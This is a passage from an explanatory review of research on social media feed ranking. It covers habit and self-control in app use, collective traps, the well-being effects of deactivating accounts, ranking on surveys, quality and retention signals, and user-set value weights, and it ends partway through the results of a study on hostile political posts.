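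The best-known result, that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, comes from combining the two parts of the experiment. In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day, and Allcott and colleagues assume that this removed the whole self-control problem. But using an app less also weakens the habit. The effect of the payments fell from 56 minutes to 19, so each minute of use leads to about 19/56, or 0.34, minutes in the next three-week period. From the later fall to 12 minutes, the model infers that about 30 percent of the habit survives from one period to the next. The later effects of one minute therefore add up to

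0.34 + 0.34 × 0.3 + 0.34 × 0.3² + … = 0.34/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.49

In the long run, the total reduction *x* is the direct effect of better self-control plus the effect of a weaker habit:

*x* = 24.3 + 0.49*x*, which gives *x* ≈ 48 minutes

Forty-eight minutes is 31 percent of 153 minutes. By this reasoning, the effect of the limits should have grown as habits faded. Instead it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week, which weakens the estimate, though perhaps people just lost motivation. The participants had also volunteered during a pandemic, and the 153 minutes include some web browsing that was not social media. However, most of the researchers' alternative estimates were higher than 31 percent.

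The researchers estimate that losing control of a third of one's time on these apps costs each person roughly 22 cents a day, or about $19 billion a year across 240 million American users. The loss in value is proportionally smaller than the loss of time because the extra minutes are worth only a little less to the user than whatever else she would have done. The researchers caution that they can't do a full welfare analysis because they don't know how the effects of lower use would build up over time.

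The experiment supports the idea behind Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user with two selves, that part of a session happens against the user's own plans. The model also assumes that users foresee this, which the experiment shows is only slightly wrong. People who had neither payments nor limits underestimated their use over the next three weeks by 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent.

### The price of leaving alone and of everyone leaving

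A person can have perfect self-control and still be worse off because a platform exists. If her friends make all their plans on Instagram, she may join to avoid being left out, even though she would prefer that none of them had it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues call this a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). They looked for it in 2023 among American college students, with main samples of 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

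Through a series of offers, the researchers found, to within $20, the lowest payment each student would take to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked for her price if they also asked all the other participating students at her university to leave. Finally, they let her decide whether to deactivate everyone's accounts, including her own. If she preferred to do so, they offered her various amounts of money to keep the accounts on, which showed how much she would give up to have everyone leave.

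| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to leave when others have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Payment wanted for everyone to leave | −$24 | −$6 |
| Share who would rather everyone left | 60% | 46% |

A negative payment means that the average user would pay for the shutdown. To see how one person can want $55 to leave and also be willing to pay $24 for everyone to leave, set the value of a world without TikTok at zero. Let *U* be the value of using TikTok while others use it, and *N* the value of not using it while others do. Then:

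payment to leave alone = *U* − *N* = 55

payment for everyone to leave = *U* = −24

The average user is $24 worse off than she would be if TikTok didn't exist. If she alone gave it up, she would be $79 worse off than in a world without it, so she stays. A study that asked only how much she would need to be paid to quit alone would count the $55 difference as a benefit from TikTok.

The result for Instagram is weaker. Slightly more than half of its users did not want everyone to leave, and the median user would have wanted to be paid $10 to agree.

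Bursztyn and colleagues never shut down a platform on any campus. They had told students that they would do so only if they recruited two-thirds of a university, and they didn't reach that share anywhere. They concede that this approach may come close to deception. Instagram users put the chance of a shutdown at about 45 percent on average, and students who thought it more likely gave more negative values. Many users refused to take part. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 percent said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed. The main sample therefore probably overstates how many students feel trapped, but the number is still large.

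When the researchers put the same questions to users of map apps, the average user wanted a substantial payment to accept everyone losing the apps. General hostility to phones or technology companies therefore doesn't explain the answers about TikTok. The comparison with maps can't rule out that some students wanted to stop their classmates from using TikTok for the classmates' own good.

Students most often said they stayed because they feared missing out. In the policy brief *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) argue that a company can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product, and that their findings strengthen the case for regulating features that do this.

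### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

Prices show what people expect to lose by leaving a platform, which may differ from how they feel afterward. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied how people feel after leaving in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, part of the same project with Meta that produced the 2020 feed experiments. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered $150 to a random 27 percent of these users to stay off it for the six weeks before the US election, and $25 to the rest to stay off for only the first week.

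After the election, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Either effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the change is equivalent to about 4 in 100 people saying they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes". In a review of 419 trials, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improved well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average, more than four times the Facebook effect.

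The Facebook result remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the 61 outcomes they tested, but the Instagram result did not. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111, which fits public worries about that group, but the researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, so it needs confirmation. Heavier users did not benefit significantly more than lighter ones. The researchers also tried the usual non-experimental methods on their own data, such as comparing people who use a platform a lot with people who use it little. These methods gave results that were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the opposite sign to the experiment's.

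Seven smaller experiments had found an average improvement of 0.11, but with much wider margins of error. Fewer than 1 percent of the people Meta invited to the 2020 study completed it, and all participants knew they were in an experiment about leaving social media, which may have influenced their answers.

The students in the trap study wanted an average of $47 to leave Instagram on their own, while people who did leave felt, if anything, slightly better. The samples differ, but both results could hold for the same person. She may overestimate how much she will miss Instagram, or she may value things that don't affect her mood, such as hearing about a party. The people who left also had friends who stayed on the platform. If being left out is as bad as the students' answers suggest, people might feel a larger improvement in an experiment where whole groups of friends left together.

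### A platform's effect and its ranking's effect

None of these three studies changed how a platform ranks posts. People who deactivate Facebook escape its ranker, but they also lose their groups, event invitations, notifications and news of their friends. So although the studies show that use is a poor measure of welfare, they don't show how much of the harm comes from ranking by predicted engagement.

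Some of the harm to users must have causes other than ranking by engagement. Allcott and colleagues cite research by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, who found that Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook had no news feed then, so feed ranking could not have caused this effect. Fear of missing out could also trap people on a platform with a chronological feed, because it depends on who else uses the platform. In *Digital Addiction*, participants set stricter limits on web browsers than on anything except Facebook, although browsers don't rank content themselves. But people also use browsers to visit sites that rank by engagement.

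The deactivation results could also understate the harm from ranking. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it, but they moved to other apps and used their phones about as much as before. Those who left Facebook replaced about three-quarters of the time they gave up. The experiment therefore largely compared Instagram and Facebook with other apps, including TikTok, YouTube and Twitter, which also rank by predicted engagement. If all these apps harm users in the same way, comparing them won't reveal that harm.

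Feed-switching experiments come closer to isolating the ranker's effect, because participants keep their accounts and friends. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect of X's algorithm on well-being, but too few people switched it on for the study to reliably detect an effect as small as the one found for Facebook.

### Training a ranker on quick choices

One welfare problem directly concerns the ranker, which learns from clicks that can be mindless, as Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues note in *The Inversion Problem* (2023). *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) examines a case where this affects other people as well as the user. Psychologists have found that snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones, so a ranker trained on snap decisions may learn a prejudice that its users would reject on reflection.

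In their model, a post is worth *u* to the user, and she engages with it with probability

1/(1 + *e*^(−*u*(1 − *b*)))

where *b* is zero for posts by her own group. For posts by another group, *b* is larger when she chooses quickly. Take two posts, one from each group, that are both worth 2 to her. She engages with her own group's post 88 percent of the time. If *b* is 0.1 when she thinks it over and 0.5 when she scrolls fast (both numbers are invented), she engages with the other group's post 86 percent of the time after thought and 73 percent in haste. A ranker trained on hasty choices would put it below an own-group post worth only 1.1 to her, which she would engage with 75 percent of the time.

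Prediction can then magnify the bias. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a ranker uses only the group a post's author belongs to, and that people click on 51 percent of posts by their own group and 49 percent of other posts. The difference would be hard to notice in anyone's behaviour, but the ranker would score every own-group post 0.51 and every other post 0.49, and so place all the own-group posts first. Real rankers use many more facts about each post, which weakens the effect, but the averages they learn still leave out much of the random variation that hides a small bias in individual choices.

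Agan and colleagues tested the first part of the argument in a laboratory. Participants chose among films recommended by strangers, and the researchers randomly assigned each stranger a name that suggested either the participant's own group or another one. Participants favoured recommendations from their own group, especially when rushed. A recommender trained on the rushed choices was more biased than one trained on the unhurried choices.

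The researchers then compared two Facebook algorithms, the News Feed and "People You May Know". Participants confirmed that they scrolled through the News Feed quickly but took more care over friend suggestions, since accepting one means adding a friend. They also rated how much they wanted to see each post or suggested friend. In the United States, the News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than equally wanted posts by friends of the user's own race. Posts by own-race friends in the least-wanted quarter ranked nearly as high as posts by other-race friends in the second-least-wanted quarter. The researchers found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims in India. They detected no bias in the friend suggestions in either country.

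Participants may have overstated how much they wanted to see posts by other groups. But they didn't know the study was about discrimination, and if they had been trying to look good, the friend suggestions should have appeared biased too. A more serious problem is that the two algorithms differ in many ways besides how quickly people choose, and outsiders can't see how either one works. The laboratory test is therefore better evidence for the cause, while the Facebook comparison is better evidence that it may matter in practice.

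If the explanation is right, platforms could reduce the bias by learning more from actions that people think about before taking. But an action that takes more effort doesn't always express approval, as Facebook's angry emoji and angry replies on X show.

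## Tests by platforms of ranking on surveys, quality and long-term use

Platforms can train a ranker on users' survey answers about posts as well as on their hasty clicks. Several companies now predict these answers and use the predictions in ranking. Some also give weight to their own ratings of a post's quality, or to actions that tend to precede weeks of further use. Companies can test these changes on millions of people, but they also decide which results to publish.

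*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reviews many of the public results. It draws on published and leaked documents and a one-day workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms and several research institutions. Five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about individual items. The workshop was off the record, so readers can't tell which of its anonymous statements concern Pinterest or LinkedIn, which employ some of the authors.

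### From a survey answer to a ranking score

A platform first asks a small sample of viewers about something they have just seen. Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos, asks "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). Kuaishou asks whether the viewer is satisfied with the video. It shows this question on about 0.5 percent of views, and viewers click on fewer than 2 percent of those questions, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), so the company gets less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

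People who answer surveys differ from people who ignore them, so the platform has to correct for who responded. Suppose it surveys 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users. 100 heavy users answer, and 80 of them are satisfied. Only 20 light users answer, and 8 of them are satisfied. The raw share of satisfied answers is 88 out of 120, or 73 percent. Since 1 in 10 heavy users and 1 in 50 light users answered, the platform counts each heavy user's answer 10 times and each light user's 50 times, and the share falls to 60 percent.

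*Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, describes a version of this correction that uses age, region, activity and time since joining. It works only if the people who answer resemble those in their group who don't. It also can't make up for answers the platform never sought. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of a video, so people who swipe away at once aren't asked. Bakhshi and colleagues asked about skipped videos too.

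The answers then become training data for a model that predicts what any user would say about any item. Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote the review, said in an interview in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that this uses the same technology as predicting a click. Meta's model for Reels takes the main ranker's existing predictions as inputs, along with data on the user and the video, and produces the probability of a favourable answer. Reusing those predictions lets a few thousand answers a day inform the ranking of every video. But if a video that a user will regret and one that she will value have the same inputs, the model will give them the same probability.

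Li and colleagues train the main ranker on the answers directly. Ordinary training would swamp so few answers with data on behaviour, so they give the answers a separate set of parameters. They also train on pairs of videos, using a method from language models called direct preference optimisation. In its standard form, the system tries to reduce

−log σ(β[log(π(*x*⁺)/π₀(*x*⁺)) − log(π(*x*⁻)/π₀(*x*⁻))])

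where *x*⁺ is the video the user preferred, *x*⁻ is the other one, π is the ranker's probability of recommending a video, and π₀ is the probability under a reference model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. If both videos start at 2 percent and the ranker moves the preferred one to 3 percent and the other to 1 percent, the quantity falls from 0.69 to 0.29 with β = 1. Kuaishou's ranker changes continuously, so Li and colleagues use the network that learns from the questionnaires in place of a fixed reference model.

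They report that measures of satisfaction improved in live tests. To check that the survey answers were meaningful, they showed that satisfied users had engaged with the video more than they usually did, and dissatisfied users less. That is reassuring, but the answers would add nothing to the click data if they always agreed with behaviour.

The last step is to add the prediction to the ranking score. In the formula that Bakhshi and colleagues tested, *p* is the predicted probability of a favourable answer:

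- If *p* is above 0.76, new score = old score + α.
- If *p* is below 0.38, new score = old score − β(0.38 − *p*).
- Otherwise the score stays the same.

They set the upper limit so that 80 percent of the favourable predictions above it were right, and the lower limit so that 60 percent of the unfavourable predictions below it were right. The scores and weights in this example are invented.

| | Celebrity quarrel | Guide to pruning apple trees |
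|---|---|---|
| Old score | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Probability of a favourable answer | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| New score with α = 0.01, β = 0.1 | 0.492 | 0.47 |
| New score with α = 0.03, β = 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The quarrel stays first with the smaller weights, but the pruning guide overtakes it with the larger ones. In both cases the platform still sorts by one number, and its staff choose how much the users' answers count.

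### Two survey models at Meta

Before it had the Reels model, Meta inferred people's interests from their behaviour with simple rules. It compared both methods with survey answers:

| | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

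These percentages imply that about 39 percent of answers counted as a match. Out of 1,000 videos, the old rules would pick about 370, of which 178 would be matches, while the new model would pick about 410, of which 260 would be matches. The old rules were a weak baseline, since predicting "no match" for every video would have been correct about 61 percent of the time, slightly more often than the rules were.

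Meta then tested the model in live ranking on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent, total engagement rose by 5.2 percent, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34 percent. The company also says that people came back more, but gives no figure. The better ratings show that the model did what its engineers had trained it to do. The rise in engagement is more surprising, because adding another goal to a score usually worsens results on the original goal. Meta doesn't define total engagement or give margins of error, so outsiders can't judge how meaningful the rise is.

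Bakhshi and colleagues asked viewers how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. They asked other users either the interest question or whether the video had been worth their time. They then tried to predict who would watch videos again the next day. Predictions from past behaviour and other data were right 78 percent of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83 percent, while adding either of the other answers made no significant difference.

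Meta built its Reels model on one of the two questions that didn't help, the one about interest, and says the model improved retention. Both findings can be true, because an answer may say little about whether a particular person will return tomorrow, while a feed with more videos that get good answers may still bring more people back. But the comparison is a reason to want the retention figure that Meta left out.

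Bakhshi and colleagues tested their formula for 14 days on an unnamed social platform. The table shows some results with 95 percent margins of error. The paper labels the figures both as percent changes and as percentage points, but only a percent change makes sense for sessions.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 ± 0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 ± 0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 ± 0.085 |
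| Reported content | −1.36 ± 0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 ± 1.3 |

Visits rose by about three per 10,000. Complaints fell by much larger percentages, so the change seems to have removed things people disliked without much affecting how often they visited. The researchers say their results don't establish longer-term effects on users.

Their question also measures how likely people think they are to return, rather than how satisfied they are. A person who opens the app every night and wishes she didn't could truthfully answer that she is very likely to return. She gives this answer directly, so it isn't inferred from clicks, but it is still a prediction of what she will do and doesn't show whether she wants to do it.

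### How the wording changes the answer

When a platform ranks by survey answers, its choice of question determines what it ranks for. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that users respond differently when asked if a post makes them angry than when asked if it would make people angry. Answers also differ between liking a post and thinking it is good for the world. On five-point scales, nearly everyone picks 4 or 5. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly favorable options, from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

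A platform can also search for question wording that leads users to give answers supporting a decision its staff have already made. According to the review, it is possible "to find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". In 2020, it came to light that Facebook had used a "good for the world" question in demoting posts. Former employees have claimed that the company chose this question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

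One platform at the workshop said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real survey answers, which means they accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in the answers. The predictions can still improve a feed on average, as rough predictions of clicks do, but they will often be wrong about a particular person and post. Several platforms also found that the same model did better on some subjects than on others.

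Few effects of survey ranking were published before 2025. When Facebook added predicted answers to the survey question "worth your time" to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12 percent in a 15-day test. YouTube has said it uses survey responses to predict how all users would respond, and its 2019 paper describes how such predictions enter the ranking. The review lists no measured effect of the surveys on YouTube's viewers.

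Platforms have also looked for signals that resemble survey answers but are easier to collect. Facebook and Instagram put a small X on each post that removes it from the user's feed. Facebook trained a model to predict clicks on the X and similar negative feedback, and used the predictions in ranking. In a 2022 analysis, the change raised the "worth your time" measure by 3.3 percent and cut the prevalence of viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 percent. People use negative reactions about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones, so here too the ranker learns from a small minority.

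### Minimums and whole lists

Adding a survey prediction to the score is one way to pursue two goals. A platform can also set a minimum for one goal and maximise the other. It can apply the minimum to each item or to the list as a whole, and the results differ a lot. Suppose a feed has room for three of these six videos, with invented values:

| Video | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
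| Engagement | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Predicted survey rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

| Method | Videos chosen | Total engagement | Total rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest engagement | A, B, C | 24 | 6 |
| Rating of at least 5 for each video | D, E, F | 11 | 24 |
| Total rating of at least 15 | A, D, E | 18 | 16 |
| Highest engagement + 0.75 × rating | A, D, E | 18 | 16 |

A minimum for the whole list reduces engagement less than a minimum for each video, because well-rated videos can make up for a poor one. The minimum for the list picks the same videos as the weighted sum in the last row. In general, a minimum for a list's total works much like a weighted sum whose weight the system has to find, and the harder the minimum is to reach, the larger that weight becomes. The two don't always pick the same options, because a weighted sum can miss balanced options whatever weights it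 uses.

With a weighted sum, the company's staff decide in advance how much engagement they will give up for a point of rating, and the feed's total rating depends on which videos are available. With a minimum, they set the lowest total rating they will accept instead, so the loss of engagement varies with the videos available. For a user whose three most engaging videos already have a total rating of 15, the minimum doesn't reduce engagement at all. Companies also set minimums for engagement, such as Zuckerberg's condition that limiting downstream predictions must not reduce MSI by much.

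A minimum for the whole list makes sense only if good items compensate for bad ones. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which are harmless to most people but may hurt someone with an eating disorder. Showing that person excellent videos before and after wouldn't repair the harm. A platform could also meet a target for the average viewer while a few people get feeds full of such videos. The review cites a change at YouTube intended to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5 percent of users who saw the most of it.

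All four methods in the table still rate each video separately. If D and E are near-copies, the second one a viewer sees may deserve only half its rating. The list A, D, E then has a total rating of at most 12.5, below the minimum of 15. Among the lists that meet the minimum, A, D, F has the highest engagement, at 16. To find it, the system has to compare whole lists. That is easy with six videos, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 videos from 100, ignoring order. Practical systems, such as UniRank, build a list step by step instead of trying every combination.

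### Quality scores and long-term rewards

A survey prediction estimates one person's opinion of an item, whereas a quality score is the same for every viewer and rates how likely the item is to be, for example, clickbait, spam or an unoriginal copy. Paid raters assign some of these scores, and classifiers trained on human ratings assign others. Facebook found in 2020 that comments with engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of higher quality than those with engagement from one side, so the mix of people who respond can also indicate quality.

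Many workshop participants had found that items with high predicted engagement tended to have low quality, especially in politics and health. Outsiders can't confirm this by collecting feeds. Suppose a platform shows only posts whose engagement and quality, each out of 10, add up to at least 10. A post with an engagement of 2 appears only if its quality is at least 8, while a post with an engagement of 9 can appear with a quality of 1. Among the posts people see, those with lower engagement will tend to have higher quality, even if the two are unrelated across all posts.

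Two tests suggest that ranking with quality scores lowers use at first and raises it later. Facebook removed some of these scores from the ranking for a random group of users, and the scores against clickbait and pages crammed with advertisements mattered most. After a month, the group saw about 0.4 percent more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active. YouTube demoted videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.

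Companies typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks of testing, when both of these tests would probably have favoured the lower-quality feed. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee who co-wrote the review, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept a loss in their current metrics for a gain that takes two years to appear.

Platforms can deal with the delay by estimating long-term effects early and training the ranker on the estimates. *GenRec* (2026) describes how Netflix does this in a ranker built on a language model. If every past play counted equally in training, the model might favour binge-watching over discovery, or titles that get an immediate click. Netflix therefore uses separate reward models to estimate how strongly each kind of short-term action is associated with good long-term outcomes, and gives actions with higher estimates more weight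 in training.

The engineers call these rewards proxies for long-term satisfaction, because the real outcomes are slow to appear and noisy. Netflix ultimately wants to retain members. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), its recommender optimises for plays and thumbs ratings because they stand in for whether members stay. Because members pay to stay, retention is better evidence of value on Netflix than on a free app, though some people stay because they forget to cancel.

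*Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports a live test of the same idea on a shelf of recommended shows. The new system used feedback as it came in to estimate how much people would keep using a show. For each recommendation displayed, people used the recommended show on 7 percent more days in the next 60 and spent over 10 percent more minutes on it. They discovered slightly fewer shows per recommendation, so the change would have failed a test that measured only discoveries.

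### Whether quality pays for itself

If better content brings people back, a company can provide it without outside pressure if it is more patient. Iyer and Stray hope that evidence of this kind will persuade companies. Stray also defends retention as a measure of value. He told Hendrix that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it.

The evidence is better for some kinds of quality than for others. The Facebook and YouTube tests covered clickbait, pages full of advertisements and trashy videos, which disappoint people who click on them. The Integrity Institute's *Ranking by Engagement* separates such low-quality content from "sensitive" content, which includes nudity, hate speech and partisan speech. Sensitive content typically attracts users and raises retention. Platforms that asked users about it were often disappointed to get fairly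 positive answers. A company that considered only retention would therefore have reason to remove clickbait but might have reason to keep hate speech, whose main victims may not be its readers.

Ranking for retention can also reward habit. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against inferring what people want from what they do, and their warning applies to return visits as well as to clicks. If a ranker were trained on 60 days of use, the kind of habit that Allcott and colleagues measured would count as success, and so would someone staying on TikTok only because her friends are there.

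Evidence that quality helps retention doesn't establish that retention helps users. Surveys rarely show the gains in happiness that might be expected if higher retention came from happier users. In a 2018 test at Facebook, the change to meaningful social interactions raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the change and a group that had gone six months without it. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. Ranking could still affect well-being, because a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people, and these tests miss any change in what publishers produce.

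Nearly all the evidence for the argument comes from the companies. The workshop's statements are anonymous, YouTube's figures come from one of its executives, and the review does not give the size of Facebook's two-year result. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention and that other survey models did not. In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps retention. Bakhshi and colleagues have since reported a 0.030 percent increase in sessions over two weeks, but nobody outside Meta can repeat the test. In *Better Feeds* (2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute, whose expert group included Stray and Narayanan, asks platforms to disclose their ranking weights and how they measure long-term value to users.

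### The Facebook study by outside researchers

Outside researchers got a chance to test a feed that learns from what users say. In the WIRED article *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, Stray and Hadfield (2023) describe two years of work with Meta employees and researchers from Toronto, Berkeley, MIT, Harvard, Stanford and South Korea's KAIST. The group planned to change Facebook's ranking for volunteers so that their feeds would respond to their feedback over several months.

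That would be much longer than the 14 days of Meta's later test, and people outside the company would have helped decide what to measure. People who volunteer for such a study may be more willing than most users to say what they think of their feed, so the results might not apply to all users. More than three years later, no results appear to be public.

Platforms rarely let academics run experiments on their systems, as *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) points out. The most notable exception it gives is the set of studies on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, but none of the feeds tested in those studies ranked posts by what users said they wanted.

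## Independent tests of ranking by values and of user choice

Researchers can change what volunteers see without a platform's help by using a browser extension that intercepts the posts X or Facebook sends to a volunteer's computer and reorders them before they appear. The platform still picks the posts, and the extension doesn't work in a phone app. But the researchers control the reordering, and the company has no say in whether they publish the results. Some of these projects let users choose the ranking criteria, while in others the researchers choose them.

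### A weighted sum that the user sets

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues describe a ranker that uses the same 19 Schwartz values with which Epstein and colleagues compared X's choices and its users' priorities. A language model, GPT-4o, labels each post with a number for each value, from 0 if the post doesn't support the value to 6 if it supports it strongly. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, depending on whether she wants to see less or more of it. The score of a post is then

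score = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*₁₉*v*₁₉

where each *w* is one of the user's weights and each *v* is the post's label for the same value. If two posts tie, they stay in the order that X gave them.

In this invented example, a user wants to see a lot about caring, something about achievement and less about wealth. She leaves the other 16 weights at zero. Post A is by a nurse whose team has opened a free clinic, and post B is by a founder who has just sold his company.

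| Value | User's weight | A's label | Added to A's score | B's label | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Wealth | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −2.5 |
| Total | | | **5** | | **0.5** |

If she raised achievement to 1 and put wealth back to zero, both posts would score 6, and X's order would decide between them.

This is the same dot product that matrix factorisation uses to match users with films, except that every dimension has a name and the user chooses her own numbers. It replaces X's weighted sum of predicted actions with one whose weights she can see and set. It still reduces each post to a single number, so a post with a caring label of 5 and nothing else would tie with the nurse's post under the original weights. She also can't use it to ask for something that depends on context, such as more about security but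 only in political posts.

The labels also lose information, because a post that contradicts a value gets a 0, the same as a post unrelated to that value. If the user asked only for more posts that express caring, a post that mocked charity would score no lower than one about football.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels on 4,562 posts that at least four people had rated. The labels differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average, while a single person's ratings differed from the average of the others by 1.07, so the model was at least as close to the consensus as a typical rater. But people disagree about what a post expresses, and a user who sees bragging where most people see achievement will find the consensus label wrong.

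### Recognising a feed ranked by values

The browser extension in these studies only collected posts. Participants saw the re-ranked feeds in a single session, on a site the researchers built to look like Twitter.

In March 2025, for the first study, 141 Americans answered a 57-question survey about their values. Each then compared two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts, four times. Both feeds came from the same 270 or so posts in the participant's own "For you" feed. The researchers kept one in X's order and sorted the other by a value that the participant had ranked near the top. Participants correctly identified the feed with more of that value 76.1 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They were right 90 percent of the time for caring, 62 percent for the freedom to decide one's own actions, and 47 percent for avoiding upsetting other people.

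In the second study, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and then tried to recognise their feeds in new batches of posts. Some could move only one slider, some up to five, and some all 19. Participants were right 63.4 percent of the time overall, 72.6 percent if they moved one slider and 61.5 percent if they moved more than one.

These percentages overstate how often participants recognised the feed, because someone who can't tell the feeds apart still guesses correctly half the time. If participants either recognised the feed or guessed in each trial, they recognised it in about 52 percent of trials in the first study (52 percent plus half of the remaining 48 makes 76) and about 27 percent in the second.

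The formula explains some of the difficulty. A person who moves one slider below zero pushes some posts down but leaves all the others in X's order, so her first 20 posts may look much the same. That could be what she wanted. Recognition shows that the sliders have an effect people can notice. The researchers didn't measure whether people preferred the new feed or would still be using it a month later.

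Nineteen sliders are also a lot for a user to set. One participant who could move all of them said there "were too many options to choose from", but others were frustrated at being limited to two or five. Ratings of the task's difficulty didn't differ significantly between the groups. A platform could try to spare users the work by setting the weights from a survey of their values. But among the 47 people with all 19 sliders, the weights had an average correlation of only 0.39 with their survey answers, so what people value in life is only a rough guide to what they want to read about.

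The feeds that these 47 people made put more weight on the welfare of others than X's order did. Pleasure and novelty appeared most strongly in X's order, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as evidence that engagement ranking favours individualistic values. But they had no chronological feed for comparison, so the pattern may instead reflect how much people on X post about pleasure and novelty. The value-ranked feeds also drew only on posts that X had already selected. A platform that applied the weights earlier, when it retrieves candidate posts, could change the feed much more.

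Giving users more control could narrow their feeds. A user who dislikes posts expressing tolerance, for example, can set that value to −1. Milli and colleagues had already found that ranking a timeline by stated preferences removed many posts by political opponents. Ranking by values might have a milder effect, since people in different parties share some values, but nobody has measured this. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user can move a value away from what most other people see. That would keep some variety, but it would also restrict the choice the sliders were meant to give users.

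### Moving hostile political posts

Other researchers have chosen the values themselves, to reduce hostility between political parties. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) turned social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into objectives for ranking. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) then tested the idea on X during the 2024 American election campaign. *Science* published a version of the study in 2025.

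A language model scored every political post from 0 to 8, giving one point for each of eight attitudes the post expressed, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it scored at least 4. A post that only insulted the other party would score 1 and stay where it was. A post that also rejected any compromise, called the party's voters untrustworthy and excused cheating to beat them would score 4.

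The study had 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans with at least 5 percent political content in their feeds. It lasted ten days, and the researchers did not change the feeds for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's side, taken from other participants' feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The table gives the effects compared with people whose feeds were unchanged.

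| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

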